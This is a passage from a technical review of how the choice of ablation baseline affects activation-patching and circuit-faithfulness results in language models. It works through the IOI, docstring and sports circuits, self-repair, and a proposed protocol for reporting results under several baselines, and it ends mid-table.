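Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes, has names for what these experiments measure. Let Y(p, q) be the model's score, such as its logit difference, when it runs on prompt p but the chosen component takes its value from prompt q. With x as the clean prompt and x′ as the corrupted one:

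- total effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x′, x′)
- natural indirect effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)
- pure indirect effect = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)

The total effect is the change in the score when the whole prompt changes. The natural indirect effect is what the model loses when only this component receives its corrupted value, which is the result of noising. The pure indirect effect is what the model gains when only this component receives its clean value, which is the result of denoising. (Usage varies: Judea Pearl's original definition gives the name "natural indirect effect" to the denoising quantity.)

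*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) proves that the noising result equals the denoising result plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers usually credit the whole noising result, including the interaction term, to the component they patched.

Suppose the output is a × b, where a comes from the component and b comes from everything else. On the clean prompt, a = 3 and b = 4, and on the corrupted prompt, a = 1 and b = 2.

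| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Clean, with a corrupted | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Corrupted, with a clean | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Corrupted | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The total effect is 10. The effect of *a* is 12 − 4 = 8 under noising and 6 − 2 = 4 under denoising. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 4, which in this example equals the change in *a* times the change in *b*, or 2 × 2. If the clean value of *a* were 2 instead of 3, the interaction would fall to 1 × 2 = 2. If the output were *a* + *b*, the effect of *a* would be 2 under both noising and denoising, so there would be no interaction.

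The general result has the same form. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is at most

(distance the component moves) × (distance the rest of the model moves) × (largest curvature of the later computation between the runs)

If the later computation is linear apart from a constant, its curvature is zero, so the interaction is zero however far apart the activations are. The gates are far from linear: with inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, an AND gate computes a × b and has an interaction of +1, while an OR gate computes a + b − ab and has an interaction of −1.

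The choice of partner prompt therefore affects how well the two experiments agree. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by each effect. On IOI, the correlation between the rankings was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it came from the ABC set, which changes more of the sentence. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with ABC prompts was 0.15. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, the tool behind the X-Proportion model, the interaction term was effectively zero throughout. A circuit-finding method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones.

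On IOI, noising and denoising can rank the same head very differently. Denoising one name-mover head, number 9 in layer 9, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which put it twelfth. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Noising ranked them all in the top 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but denoising ranked only one of them there, in 19th place. Restoring their signal has little effect unless the heads that use it also have the right inputs, which they lack in a run on an ABC prompt. So switching from noising to denoising doesn't solve the ranking problem, because it recovers one part of the circuit and loses another.

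Groups of heads also interact. With ABC partners, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated, so whether they are "necessary" depends on what else the researcher has ablated.

Restoring a signal requires a corrupted prompt paired with the clean one. A mean activation usually doesn't correspond to any single prompt, so it provides no corrupted run in which to restore the clean value.

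### When every patch works and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a model without interactions. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) constructs a case where patching any one component flips the model's decision, but zero-ablating any one component does not.

The simplest version has two components. The model adds their outputs and decides "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. On a "yes" prompt each component writes 1, for a total of 2. On a "no" prompt each writes −0.5, for a total of −1. Now run the model on the "no" prompt:

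- Patching one component with its value from the "yes" prompt gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the decision changes to "yes".
- Deleting one component gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the decision remains "no".

Patching either component is sufficient to flip the answer, but neither component is necessary to keep it. The patch moves the total by 1.5, the difference between the component's values on the two prompts. Deletion moves it by only 0.5, the component's distance from zero on this prompt. Neither number determines the other, so deletion could have the larger effect in other models.

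Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, since the remaining component is enough to keep the decision unchanged. But a model with one component and a fixed offset of −0.5 gives the same result. The "no" total is still −1, patching still gives 0.5 and deletion still gives −0.5. So a constant elsewhere in the model can also keep the decision unchanged. The underlying cause is that patching and deletion use different baselines.

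Khemais found a similar gap in a small trained transformer. The model looked up values by key, and a marker indicated whether it should decode the key first. Patching the output of the first MLP block changed the answer in 85% of the test pairs. With the corresponding directions removed from the block's weights, the model still answered correctly on 57% of prompts of the kind that received the patch.

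### Self-repair

Later components can compensate for an ablated one, which further complicates claims of necessity. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer in a language model was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout was not the cause. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair.

One can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the output with the drop that its ablation causes. If a head directly adds 1 to the correct token's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.3 when the head is ablated, the rest of the model has made up 0.7. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports a similar share, about 70%, from the Hydra study. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied resample ablation to the heads of Pythia-1B over a million tokens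 of text and found incomplete self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It occurred even in the last layer, where no later head or MLP block can compensate, but the final normalisation can, by rescaling what remains.

Self-repair can hide much of the effect of ablating the IOI name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the three heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The name movers and their backups therefore behave roughly like an OR gate.

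To find such backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already ablated, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, were removed instead of the name movers, the figure fell to 40%. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any disturbance of the same size.

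It is less clear that the backups are dormant until needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose that many of them are always active and normally push *against* the component they seem to replace. In Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, the researchers found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried about half of the model's judgement that a statement was true or false. They set these neurons to a series of values, or doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from a partner statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. For small parts of the later layers, such as single neurons, they found that

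contribution to the answer = constant + slope × λ

Suppose the constant is 1 and the slope is −2. At the normal dose of 1, the neuron contributes −1, which counts against the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, and at −1 it contributes +3. Its contribution follows the same straight line throughout, though the change from negative to positive can look like a backup switching on. If a component switched on only at low doses, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as the dose fell.

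Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, although a gentle curve might fit as well as a line. The proportion of negative slopes may not generalize, because they selected parts that promote or suppress words related to truth.

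GPT-2 small may contain both counterweight and dormant backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one supposed backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after they ablated the name movers, which fits a counterweight. Another raised it by only 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the ablation, which looks more like dormancy. Three others had about the same effect before and after the ablation, so they may not be backups in either sense.

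If the counterweight account is right, the amount of self-repair also depends on the baseline. Zeros, means and resampled values leave different amounts of the original signal in place, or reverse it, and so change the opposition to it by different amounts.

A small drop after ablation doesn't show that the model made no use of the component. To test whether the model uses the component and whether it needs it, a researcher can ablate it twice. The first run lets later components respond, which tests whether the model needs the component. The second freezes the suspected backups at their normal outputs, which tests whether the model was relying on the component before the ablation. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the heads it had identified, removing the name movers did much more damage.

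### Requiring both removal and recovery

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) uses both kinds of test to search for important heads in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, each B or C, and then asked for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. The search targeted the count effect, which is how much the logit difference between the two words changed when the prompt had 150 Bs and 50 Cs instead of 50 Bs and 150 Cs.

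Li and colleagues scored each set of heads in two ways:

removal = 1 − |count effect with the heads zeroed| / |normal count effect|

recovery = 1 − |normal count effect − change caused by patching| / |normal count effect|

To measure recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with their means from prompts with the opposite count. They did this from high counts to low and from low to high, then averaged the scores. If the normal effect is 2 and patching changes the output by 1.6 in the right direction, recovery is 0.8. A change of 2.4 also scores 0.8, because the formula penalises overshooting.

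An ablation can get a high removal score just by damaging the model. If it made the model give the same output on every prompt, it would remove 100% of the count effect, whatever the heads normally did. A high recovery score requires the heads' outputs to move the answer by the right amount in the right direction. But recovery alone might not reveal that other components preserve the effect when these heads are removed.

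Li and colleagues added heads one at a time, up to 12, and judged each set by the average of the two scores. They ran a separate search for each of four ways of ordering the symbols.

| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Count effect removed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 0.823 |

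Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2–7% of the effect. Li and colleagues required a set to remove at least 85% of the effect and to reach a recovery of at least 0.70. With all the Cs first, the selected set met the recovery threshold but not the removal threshold, even with all 12 heads.

The two patching directions correspond to noising and denoising, with the high-count prompt as the clean one. Their recovery scores differed by less than 0.05 in every row, so they show no sign of a large interaction like those on the IOI task. This is only weak evidence against one, because the scores can be equal even when one direction undershoots and the other overshoots.

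Good scores on both tests don't show that the selected heads form a complete circuit. The rest of the model kept running during every patch, and Li and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the prompt, after earlier positions had processed the symbols. The heads may therefore carry the count to the output without doing any of the counting.

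## How far published circuit results depend on the baseline

The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from one test, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the circuit with means over the ABC set. Miller and colleagues re-tested that circuit and circuits from two other studies with other methods, and all three scores changed with the baseline. But other choices also changed the scores, and in another large study, zeros and means led to the same conclusions.

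### The IOI circuit

Miller and colleagues ablated either nodes or edges, and either distinguished between token positions, as the circuit does, or treated all positions alike. For the baseline, they used either mean activations over ABC prompts or activations from a single ABC prompt. They call the single-prompt baseline resampling, but in their example the ABC prompt has the same template, place and object as the original, so it is strictly a counterfactual with unrelated names.

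When only the baseline changed, resample ablation scored lower than mean ablation. The difference was highly significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. Both baselines came from ABC prompts, so both kept the information that all of those prompts share. A single resampled prompt also adds its own three names, while the mean averages the names across prompts.

The other two choices also mattered. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating nodes, and treating all positions alike gave lower scores than distinguishing between them. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim is to ablate everything outside that set. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. A faithful circuit should match the model, so a score above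 100% is no better than one below it.

The score also rose with the number of ABC prompts in the mean. This may be partly the same effect as the gap between means and resampling, since a single prompt is just the smallest possible reference set. If activations vary around their true mean with variance σ², replacing one of them with the average of n independent draws makes an expected squared change of

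σ² × (1 + 1/n)

If activations have variance σ², the expected squared distance between an activation and the mean that replaces it is 2σ² when the mean is taken over a single prompt, about 1.14σ² for the seven or so prompts per template that Wang and colleagues used, and 1.01σ² for a hundred. A mean over a small reference set is therefore partly a resampled activation, and two studies that both report "mean ablation" can get different scores just because their reference sets differ in size.

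Miller and colleagues also changed the arithmetic while leaving the ablation as it was. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing on each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gave much higher scores. Two invented prompts show how this can happen:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit's share |
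|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average of the logit differences | 2.25 | 2 | 89% |

The average of the two percentages is 137.5%, although the circuit's outputs are the same. When the full model scores the right name only slightly above the wrong one, the divisor is close to zero and the percentage can be enormous. Miller and colleagues found percentages in the tens of thousands on some prompts. Anyone comparing the baselines of two papers should therefore check that both papers divide and average in the same order.

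Even with the method fixed, the circuit's score varied widely across prompts. It was higher when the correct name came second in the opening pair, and the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit may match the model on average while doing much better on some prompts and much worse on others.

### The docstring and sports circuits

The second circuit comes from a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. The prompt lists a Python function's arguments and documents the first few, and the model has to name the next argument to document. Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit and tested it by ablating nodes with resampled activations.

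When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the baseline made a large difference, and mean ablation scored significantly higher than resample ablation. They point out that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit much less if they had tested its edges with resampling, and more if they had used means. The IOI results showed the opposite pattern, since the baseline clearly mattered for nodes but not for edges. The choice of baseline can therefore affect the results of both node and edge ablation.

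Token positions also affected the results. Some scores were low when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit's heads active only at their specified positions, which suggests that these heads also matter at other positions in the prompt.

The third circuit is for the sports task in Pythia 2.8B. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, the circuit got 0% of the answers right, the same as the fully ablated model. It did much better when they were replaced with means. The 0% is weak evidence that the circuit does nothing, because to answer correctly the circuit would have had to outweigh the evidence for a wrong sport from the rest of the model.

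The sports result also needs care because the original researchers wanted to find where in the model factual recall happens, not to find a complete circuit. Miller and colleagues say that the low score does not refute the original account. An overview table in Miller and colleagues' paper lists resampling as the original method, but their discussion of the re-test does not go into the original evaluation. The re-test shows that the score depends on the baseline, but it does not show that the original researchers chose a baseline to favor their result.

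### Circuits trained under a single baseline

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes the most extreme failures. Its method makes circuits smaller by training the model as well as searching it. Each round removes the edges that seem least important, then trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) to make the remaining circuit reproduce the original model's output. The round counts only if the model stays accurate on the task and still predicts other text well. Each removed edge carries its activation from a paired prompt with a different answer, so the baseline is counterfactual throughout.

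Under that baseline the docstring circuits worked very well. In the three models below, the final circuits had accuracies between 0.97 and 1.00. Senthil Kumar then tested circuits of fixed sizes with means on the removed edges:

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

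The model has to rank the right argument above three others from the same function, so random guessing would score 0.25. At an accuracy of 0.00, the model ranked a wrong argument above the right one on every prompt, so using the means made it do worse than guessing.

Training may be one cause of this sensitivity. The adapter learned to reproduce the right outputs while counterfactual values filled the rest of the model, so the circuit may have come to rely on those values. But training can't be the whole explanation, because Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from unmodified models with a comparable share of their edges closed.

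The paired prompts may be another cause. Each pair uses different argument names but keeps the function's shape, so a circuit can leave out edges that carry information about the shape and still get that information from the partner prompt. A mean over many different functions may not supply it. The weight-sparse study avoided paired prompts for a similar reason.

### A reversal at a single head

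In an informal experiment from a forum post, the author ablated the heads in one layer of Gemma-2-2B one at a time and measured the effect on a sparse feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing one head's output reduced the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The author concluded that the apparent link between this head and the feature was an artefact of zero ablation.

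That conclusion may be too strong. Every test prompt contained a repeat, and the mean came from those same prompts, so it may have kept part of the head's usual signal about repeats. For a different head and feature, both baselines gave a drop of about 30%. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it is a single example and can't show how common such results are.

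### Results that held

Li and Subramani provide the best evidence that a result can survive a change of baseline. They studied five language models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each task, they found the most important 10% of parts on each of 1,000 prompts, then built the circuit from the parts that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They did this once for components (heads and MLP blocks) and once for individual MLP neurons.

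They then ablated each circuit, first with zeros and then with means over the task's counterfactual prompts, and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. The circuits stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the baseline used in the test.

Besides necessity, they measured how specific each circuit was to its task. Their specificity gap is

specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated

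Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the circuits for other tasks lowers it by 25 points on average. The gap is then 35 points. A gap of zero would mean the addition circuit matters no more to addition than the other circuits do on average.

They found the important parts with two methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each part. The first, EAP-IG, averages the gradients along a path between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. The second, RelP, changes the rules for computing the gradients. The table gives averages over all models and tasks. The last column is the correlation between the accuracy lost with zeros and with means, over all 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit.

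| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 0.86 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 0.80 |

The main conclusion is the same with either baseline. Ablating a component circuit damages other tasks almost as much as its own, while ablating a neuron circuit mostly damages its own. The exceptions were RelP's component circuits in the two Gemma models, which had specificity gaps of about 13 to 16 points. But in all five models, the neuron circuits were more specific than the component circuits, whichever baseline and search method Li and Subramani used.

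The search method mattered far more than the baseline. Switching the baseline from zeros to means changed the average necessity of component circuits by 0.03, whereas switching the search method from EAP-IG to RelP changed it by 0.45. The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with only 23% of the components in either circuit appearing in both. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

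Individual numbers changed more with the baseline than the conclusion did. For neuron circuits that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap was 19.9 points under zero ablation and 32.2 under mean ablation. For neuron circuits that RelP found in the instruction-tuned version, necessity fell from 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.36 under mean ablation. Reporting only one of these numbers to two decimal places would suggest more precision than the method has.

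The correlation of 0.97 is also less impressive than it looks for some of the circuits. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks and included more than 20 of each model's 26. A language model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is likely to fail regardless of what replaces them, so the two baselines were likely to give similar results. The necessity scores for those circuits are also weaker evidence, because so few MLP blocks were left outside the circuit that no random set from the rest of the model could have contained as many.

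The neuron circuits are a better test in this respect. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG circuits averaged about 2,200 of the model's 240,000 neurons, and with one ablated, the model did much better on other tasks than on the task that circuit was found for. The two baselines could still disagree considerably on particular pairs of tasks, but correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 are good evidence that they measure much the same thing.

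### Comparing the fragile and stable results

The table sets these results beside two from earlier work, both of which ablated a single part at a time.

| Result | What researchers ablated | Baselines compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | Everything else | Mean and resample | Lower with resampling, but only clearly so for nodes |
| Docstring circuit | Everything else | Mean and resample | Much lower with resampling, for edges |
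| Sports circuit | Everything else | Mean and counterfactual | 0% with the counterfactual, far higher with means |
| Condensed docstring circuits | Everything else | Counterfactual and mean | With means, failure in two models and 0.92 in a third |
| Component circuits for six tasks | The circuit | Zero and mean | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Neuron circuits for six tasks | The circuit | Zero and mean | Correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 |
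| Blocks of MambaVision-T | One block | Mean and resample | Rank correlation of 0.96 |
| Components of GPT-2 small on IOI | One component | Zero and counterfactual | Rank correlation of 0.59 |

The circuit results that change with the baseline tend to come from tests of faithfulness, which ablate everything outside the circuit, while the stable ones tend to come from tests of necessity, which ablate the circuit itself. There are two good reasons to expect this.

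First, a faithfulness test usually ablates more of the model, so small differences between baselines can add up. Only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are in the IOI circuit. Suppose switching baselines shifts the logit difference by 0.1 for each ablated head, all in the same direction. The switch then moves the result by 11.8 in a test that ablates the other 118 heads, more than three times the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and by 2.6 in a test that ablates the 26 circuit heads. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical totals are about 1.1 and 0.5.

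Second, a circuit passes the faithfulness test only if it keeps working, which requires replacement values that don't disrupt it. To pass the necessity test, it only has to cause a failure when it is removed, and almost any bad replacement can cause one.

Senthil Kumar tested whether docstring circuits were necessary by ablating their edges with the counterfactual baseline and leaving the rest of the model intact. Median accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while ablating the same number of random edges left it at 0.97. This is strong evidence of necessity under the counterfactual baseline. But this kind of circuit can fail completely at faithfulness when the baseline is the mean, and these tests don't show whether the circuits would still be necessary under mean ablation.

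The pattern has exceptions. The ablations of single components in GPT-2 small and the forum experiment were closer to tests of necessity, and both gave different answers with different baselines. The comparison is also seriously confounded, because the faithfulness studies compared means with resampled or counterfactual activations, while Li and Subramani compared means with zeros. No study in the table used the same pair of baselines on the same circuit in both kinds of test. The evidence supports treating faithfulness scores as more sensitive to the baseline than necessity results, but it can't establish that the kind of test causes the difference.

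#### Share of the model ablated

If the amount of ablation were the real cause, results should become more stable as researchers ablate less. Senthil Kumar's observations fit this. Circuits from unmodified models generally held up under other baselines only when they kept most of the graph, and the one condensed circuit that held up kept the largest share of its edges. But keeping 5.7% of edges rather than 2.5% is a weak explanation for the difference between 0.00 and 0.92, especially with only three circuits from three different models.

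Li and Subramani's results are mixed. When they required a neuron to be important on 75% of prompts instead of 50%, the neuron circuits became five to ten times smaller, and the correlations between the baselines rose from 0.86 to 0.98 for EAP-IG and from 0.80 to 0.97 for RelP. But raising the threshold to 85% lowered the RelP correlation to 0.91. The component circuits left out a much larger part of the model than the neuron circuits did, but had the higher correlation in the main experiment.

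The share of the model ablated therefore seems to matter, but the choice of baseline can change the results of even a small ablation. On IOI, zeroing a single head, which is about as small as these experiments get, gave a noticeably different ranking of components than the counterfactual baseline did.

#### Rankings and absolute scores

The MambaVision study found that mean and resampling baselines gave different amounts of ablation damage, but the same parts mattered most under both.

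Circuit results can change with the ablation baseline. In Li and Janson's IOI results, mean ablation matched the counterfactual ranking much better than zero ablation did. In the forum experiment, the head with the largest effect on the feature under zero ablation did not reduce the feature at all under mean ablation.

Li and Subramani's results also include the reverse case, in which the scores agree across baselines but their order does not. The specificity gaps of the EAP-IG component circuits were close to zero with both baselines, which is a stable and informative result. But rankings are worth comparing only when the ranked items differ by more than the noise, and these gaps did not, so the correlation between the two sets of gaps is meaningless. When Li and Subramani kept only the components that were important on every prompt, the correlation was 0.89.

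#### Information that is the same on every prompt

In the X-Proportion model, the correct circuit depended on whether the baseline kept information that is the same on every prompt. For the same reason, ablating with zeros and ablating with means over a task should give different results whenever the ablated parts supply a lot of this information.

This does not explain the IOI re-test, because the means and the resampled activations both came from ABC prompts, so both preserved anything that was the same across those prompts. The sports result also concerns something different, the false information that an athlete from another sport introduces.

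Shared information probably matters a great deal in the experiments in *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024). They trained a transformer to edit strings according to an instruction, such as "reverse" or "copy", and looked for the neurons that carry out each of ten operations, once using mean ablation and once using zero ablation. They computed the means for each operation only from prompts for that operation, so those prompts all contained the same instruction.

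A neuron that signals "reverse" whenever that instruction appears will still do so, on average, after mean ablation. The circuit for reversing a string can then leave out the neurons that detect the instruction. A search with zero ablation has to keep them, unless the circuit can identify the operation some other way. Because each baseline gets its own search, the two circuits could differ and both be reliable. The first may correctly describe how the model carries out a known operation, and the second how it recognises the operation as well.

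With mean ablation, the circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 on their own tasks, where 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. Mondorf and colleagues also tested each circuit on the other operations, but kept the means from the circuit's original task. When they tested the "reverse" circuit on copying, the prompt contained the word "copy" while the ablated neurons were still set to their average values from "reverse" prompts. A low score could mean that the circuit lacks the neurons needed for copying, or that the replacement values carried information about reversing that steered the model away from copying.

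## Running and reporting checks under several baselines

A circuit's score depends on both the circuit and the baseline, so readers who see only one score can't tell how much the baseline contributed. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 1. The loss of the head's information may explain the whole drop, or it may explain only 0.1, with the other 0.9 caused by the replacement value disrupting the model. Running a second baseline with a different replacement value would help distinguish these cases.

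Researchers often have several defensible baselines, since even a clear claim leaves some details of the replacement open. Someone who tries five and reports the one with the best score need not be dishonest, because it is usually easy to think of a good reason for a choice afterwards, but the score will still be biased upward. If all five had the same true score and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest would be about 4.7 points too high on average. Baselines tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, which makes this bias smaller. Real differences between the baselines widen the range of scores to choose from.

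### When baselines should disagree

Reporting several baselines could make a sound result look unreliable, because many pairs of baselines are used to answer different questions and should give different results. For example, zeros and resampling gave different circuits for the X-Proportion model, and neither was a mistake.

A second baseline tests the same claim if it removes the same contrast, keeps the same things constant, and changes only details the claim doesn't specify. The table applies this criterion to the claim that a head carries information about which name repeats in an IOI prompt. The original baseline is a mean over ABC prompts.

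| Change to the experiment | Same claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other unrelated names in the ABC prompts | Yes | The claim isn't about particular names |
| A mean over 100 ABC prompts instead of 7 | Yes | It estimates the same average more precisely |
| One ABC prompt instead of a mean | Mostly | It removes the repetition but adds evidence for its own names |
| Swapped names instead of unrelated ones | No | It reverses the evidence instead of removing it |
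| Zeros | No | They also remove what all the prompts share |

If two baselines test the same claim and give conflicting results, the claim is in doubt, or at least needs a restriction such as "when the replacement is an average". If they test different claims, the difference in results is an extra finding about the model. Researchers should decide which baselines test the same claim before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome result as a test of a different claim.

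### Shared faults, compute and multiple comparisons

Agreement across baselines can come from a fault they all share, such as a fragile location or a coding error. Agreement is therefore evidence only against explanations that depend on the replacement value, so the protocol below still needs matched controls.

The extra compute is usually modest if the circuit stays fixed. Testing one circuit on 200 prompts under four more baselines takes 800 runs of the ablated model, plus the runs that supply the replacement activations. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges separately on the same prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Gradient-based searches need far less compute, so repeating one under each baseline is often practical too. Optimal constants take more compute because each one must be trained.

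Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% when there is no effect. This is a problem if the researcher claims success whenever any baseline shows an effect. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to run each test at the 1% level.

A claim that the effect appears under *every* baseline needs no correction for multiple tests. If the claim is false, at least one baseline has no real effect, and the test for that baseline has only a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. However, requiring every test to succeed makes real effects easier to miss. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, five independent tests all succeed only 33% of the time. A reasonable compromise is to base the main claim on the primary baseline and report estimates with intervals for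 the alternatives, without labeling each one significant or not.

### A protocol

1. Write down the claim, the primary baseline and the reason for choosing it, using the procedure for matching a baseline to a claim.
2. List the alternative baselines, mark which ones test the same claim, and predict roughly what each should show.
3. Find the circuit using the primary baseline, then freeze it.
4. Test the frozen circuit under every baseline, on prompts that played no part in finding it or in computing the means.
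5. Run matched controls under every baseline as well, since a random set of heads may do more damage with zeros than with means.
6. Search for a new circuit under each alternative baseline, and report these results separately.
7. Publish all the results, including failed predictions.

Rough predictions are enough, such as "swapping the names should lower the logit difference about twice as much as removing them" or "zeros should do more damage, because they also remove the signal that a name comes next".

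Holding out prompts takes care when several come from the same source. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in an open seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each trait, they divided 748 questions among five stages of the work, so that no question used to score edges or choose a circuit's size appeared in the final evaluation. They counted the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions of a question as one question. They also computed confidence intervals by resampling questions rather than individual responses, because ten responses to one question provide less evidence than ten responses to different questions.

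#### Fixed circuits and new searches

Testing a frozen circuit under another baseline shows whether that circuit works there, while searching again under that baseline shows whether it also leads to a good circuit, which may be different. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of check in their symbol-counting study, but varied the answer words instead of the baseline. They selected heads using the answer words "various" and "successful", then measured how much of the count effect the same heads removed with other pairs of answer words. They also selected new heads for each pair.

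| Answer words | Removed by the original heads | Removed by newly selected heads | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 77.2% | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| A / B | 70.4% | 86.1% | 0.39 |
| cat / dog | 38.2% | 64.2% | 0.24 |

The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The new sets could differ in size from the old ones, so the table doesn't measure the advantage of searching again. For "cat" and "dog", reporting only the new selection would have hidden how poorly the original heads transferred. A new search under each baseline can hide a fragile circuit in the same way.

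Li and colleagues also re-tested fixed heads with eight ways of replacing their outputs and reported the lowest score for each ordering of the symbols. The lowest removal scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.81, so the heads had some effect under every replacement. But in all four orderings, at least one replacement fell short of the 0.85 the study required for a strong result. The lowest score is a useful summary if all the replacements test the same claim, but otherwise it may only reflect the least relevant replacement.

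#### How much overlap to expect

A search under a new baseline may find a different circuit for reasons other than the baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for a copying task, found in five Pythia models with prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed between token frequencies, but also between repeated searches at the same frequency. Circuits found at one frequency generally worked at the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study found no reliable evidence that the models processed common and rare tokens by different mechanisms.

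A low overlap between a mean-ablation circuit and a resampling circuit is hard to interpret without a repeat search under the *same* baseline. If two mean-ablation searches on different samples of prompts overlap by 0.6, and a mean-ablation search and a resampling search overlap by 0.55, changing the baseline has made little difference. If the mean-ablation and resampling searches overlap by only 0.2, the baseline probably matters, and the next step is to test each circuit under the other's baseline. If both circuits pass, they may be alternative descriptions of the same computation.

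All of these tests should keep the same edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only the edges that the search had selected with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had a selected one. The second rule raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so changing the rule between tests could easily hide the effect of changing the baseline.

### Correlation can hide a shift

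Researchers often summarise a comparison of baselines with a single correlation. Suppose four circuits have these faithfulness scores:

| Circuit | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 |

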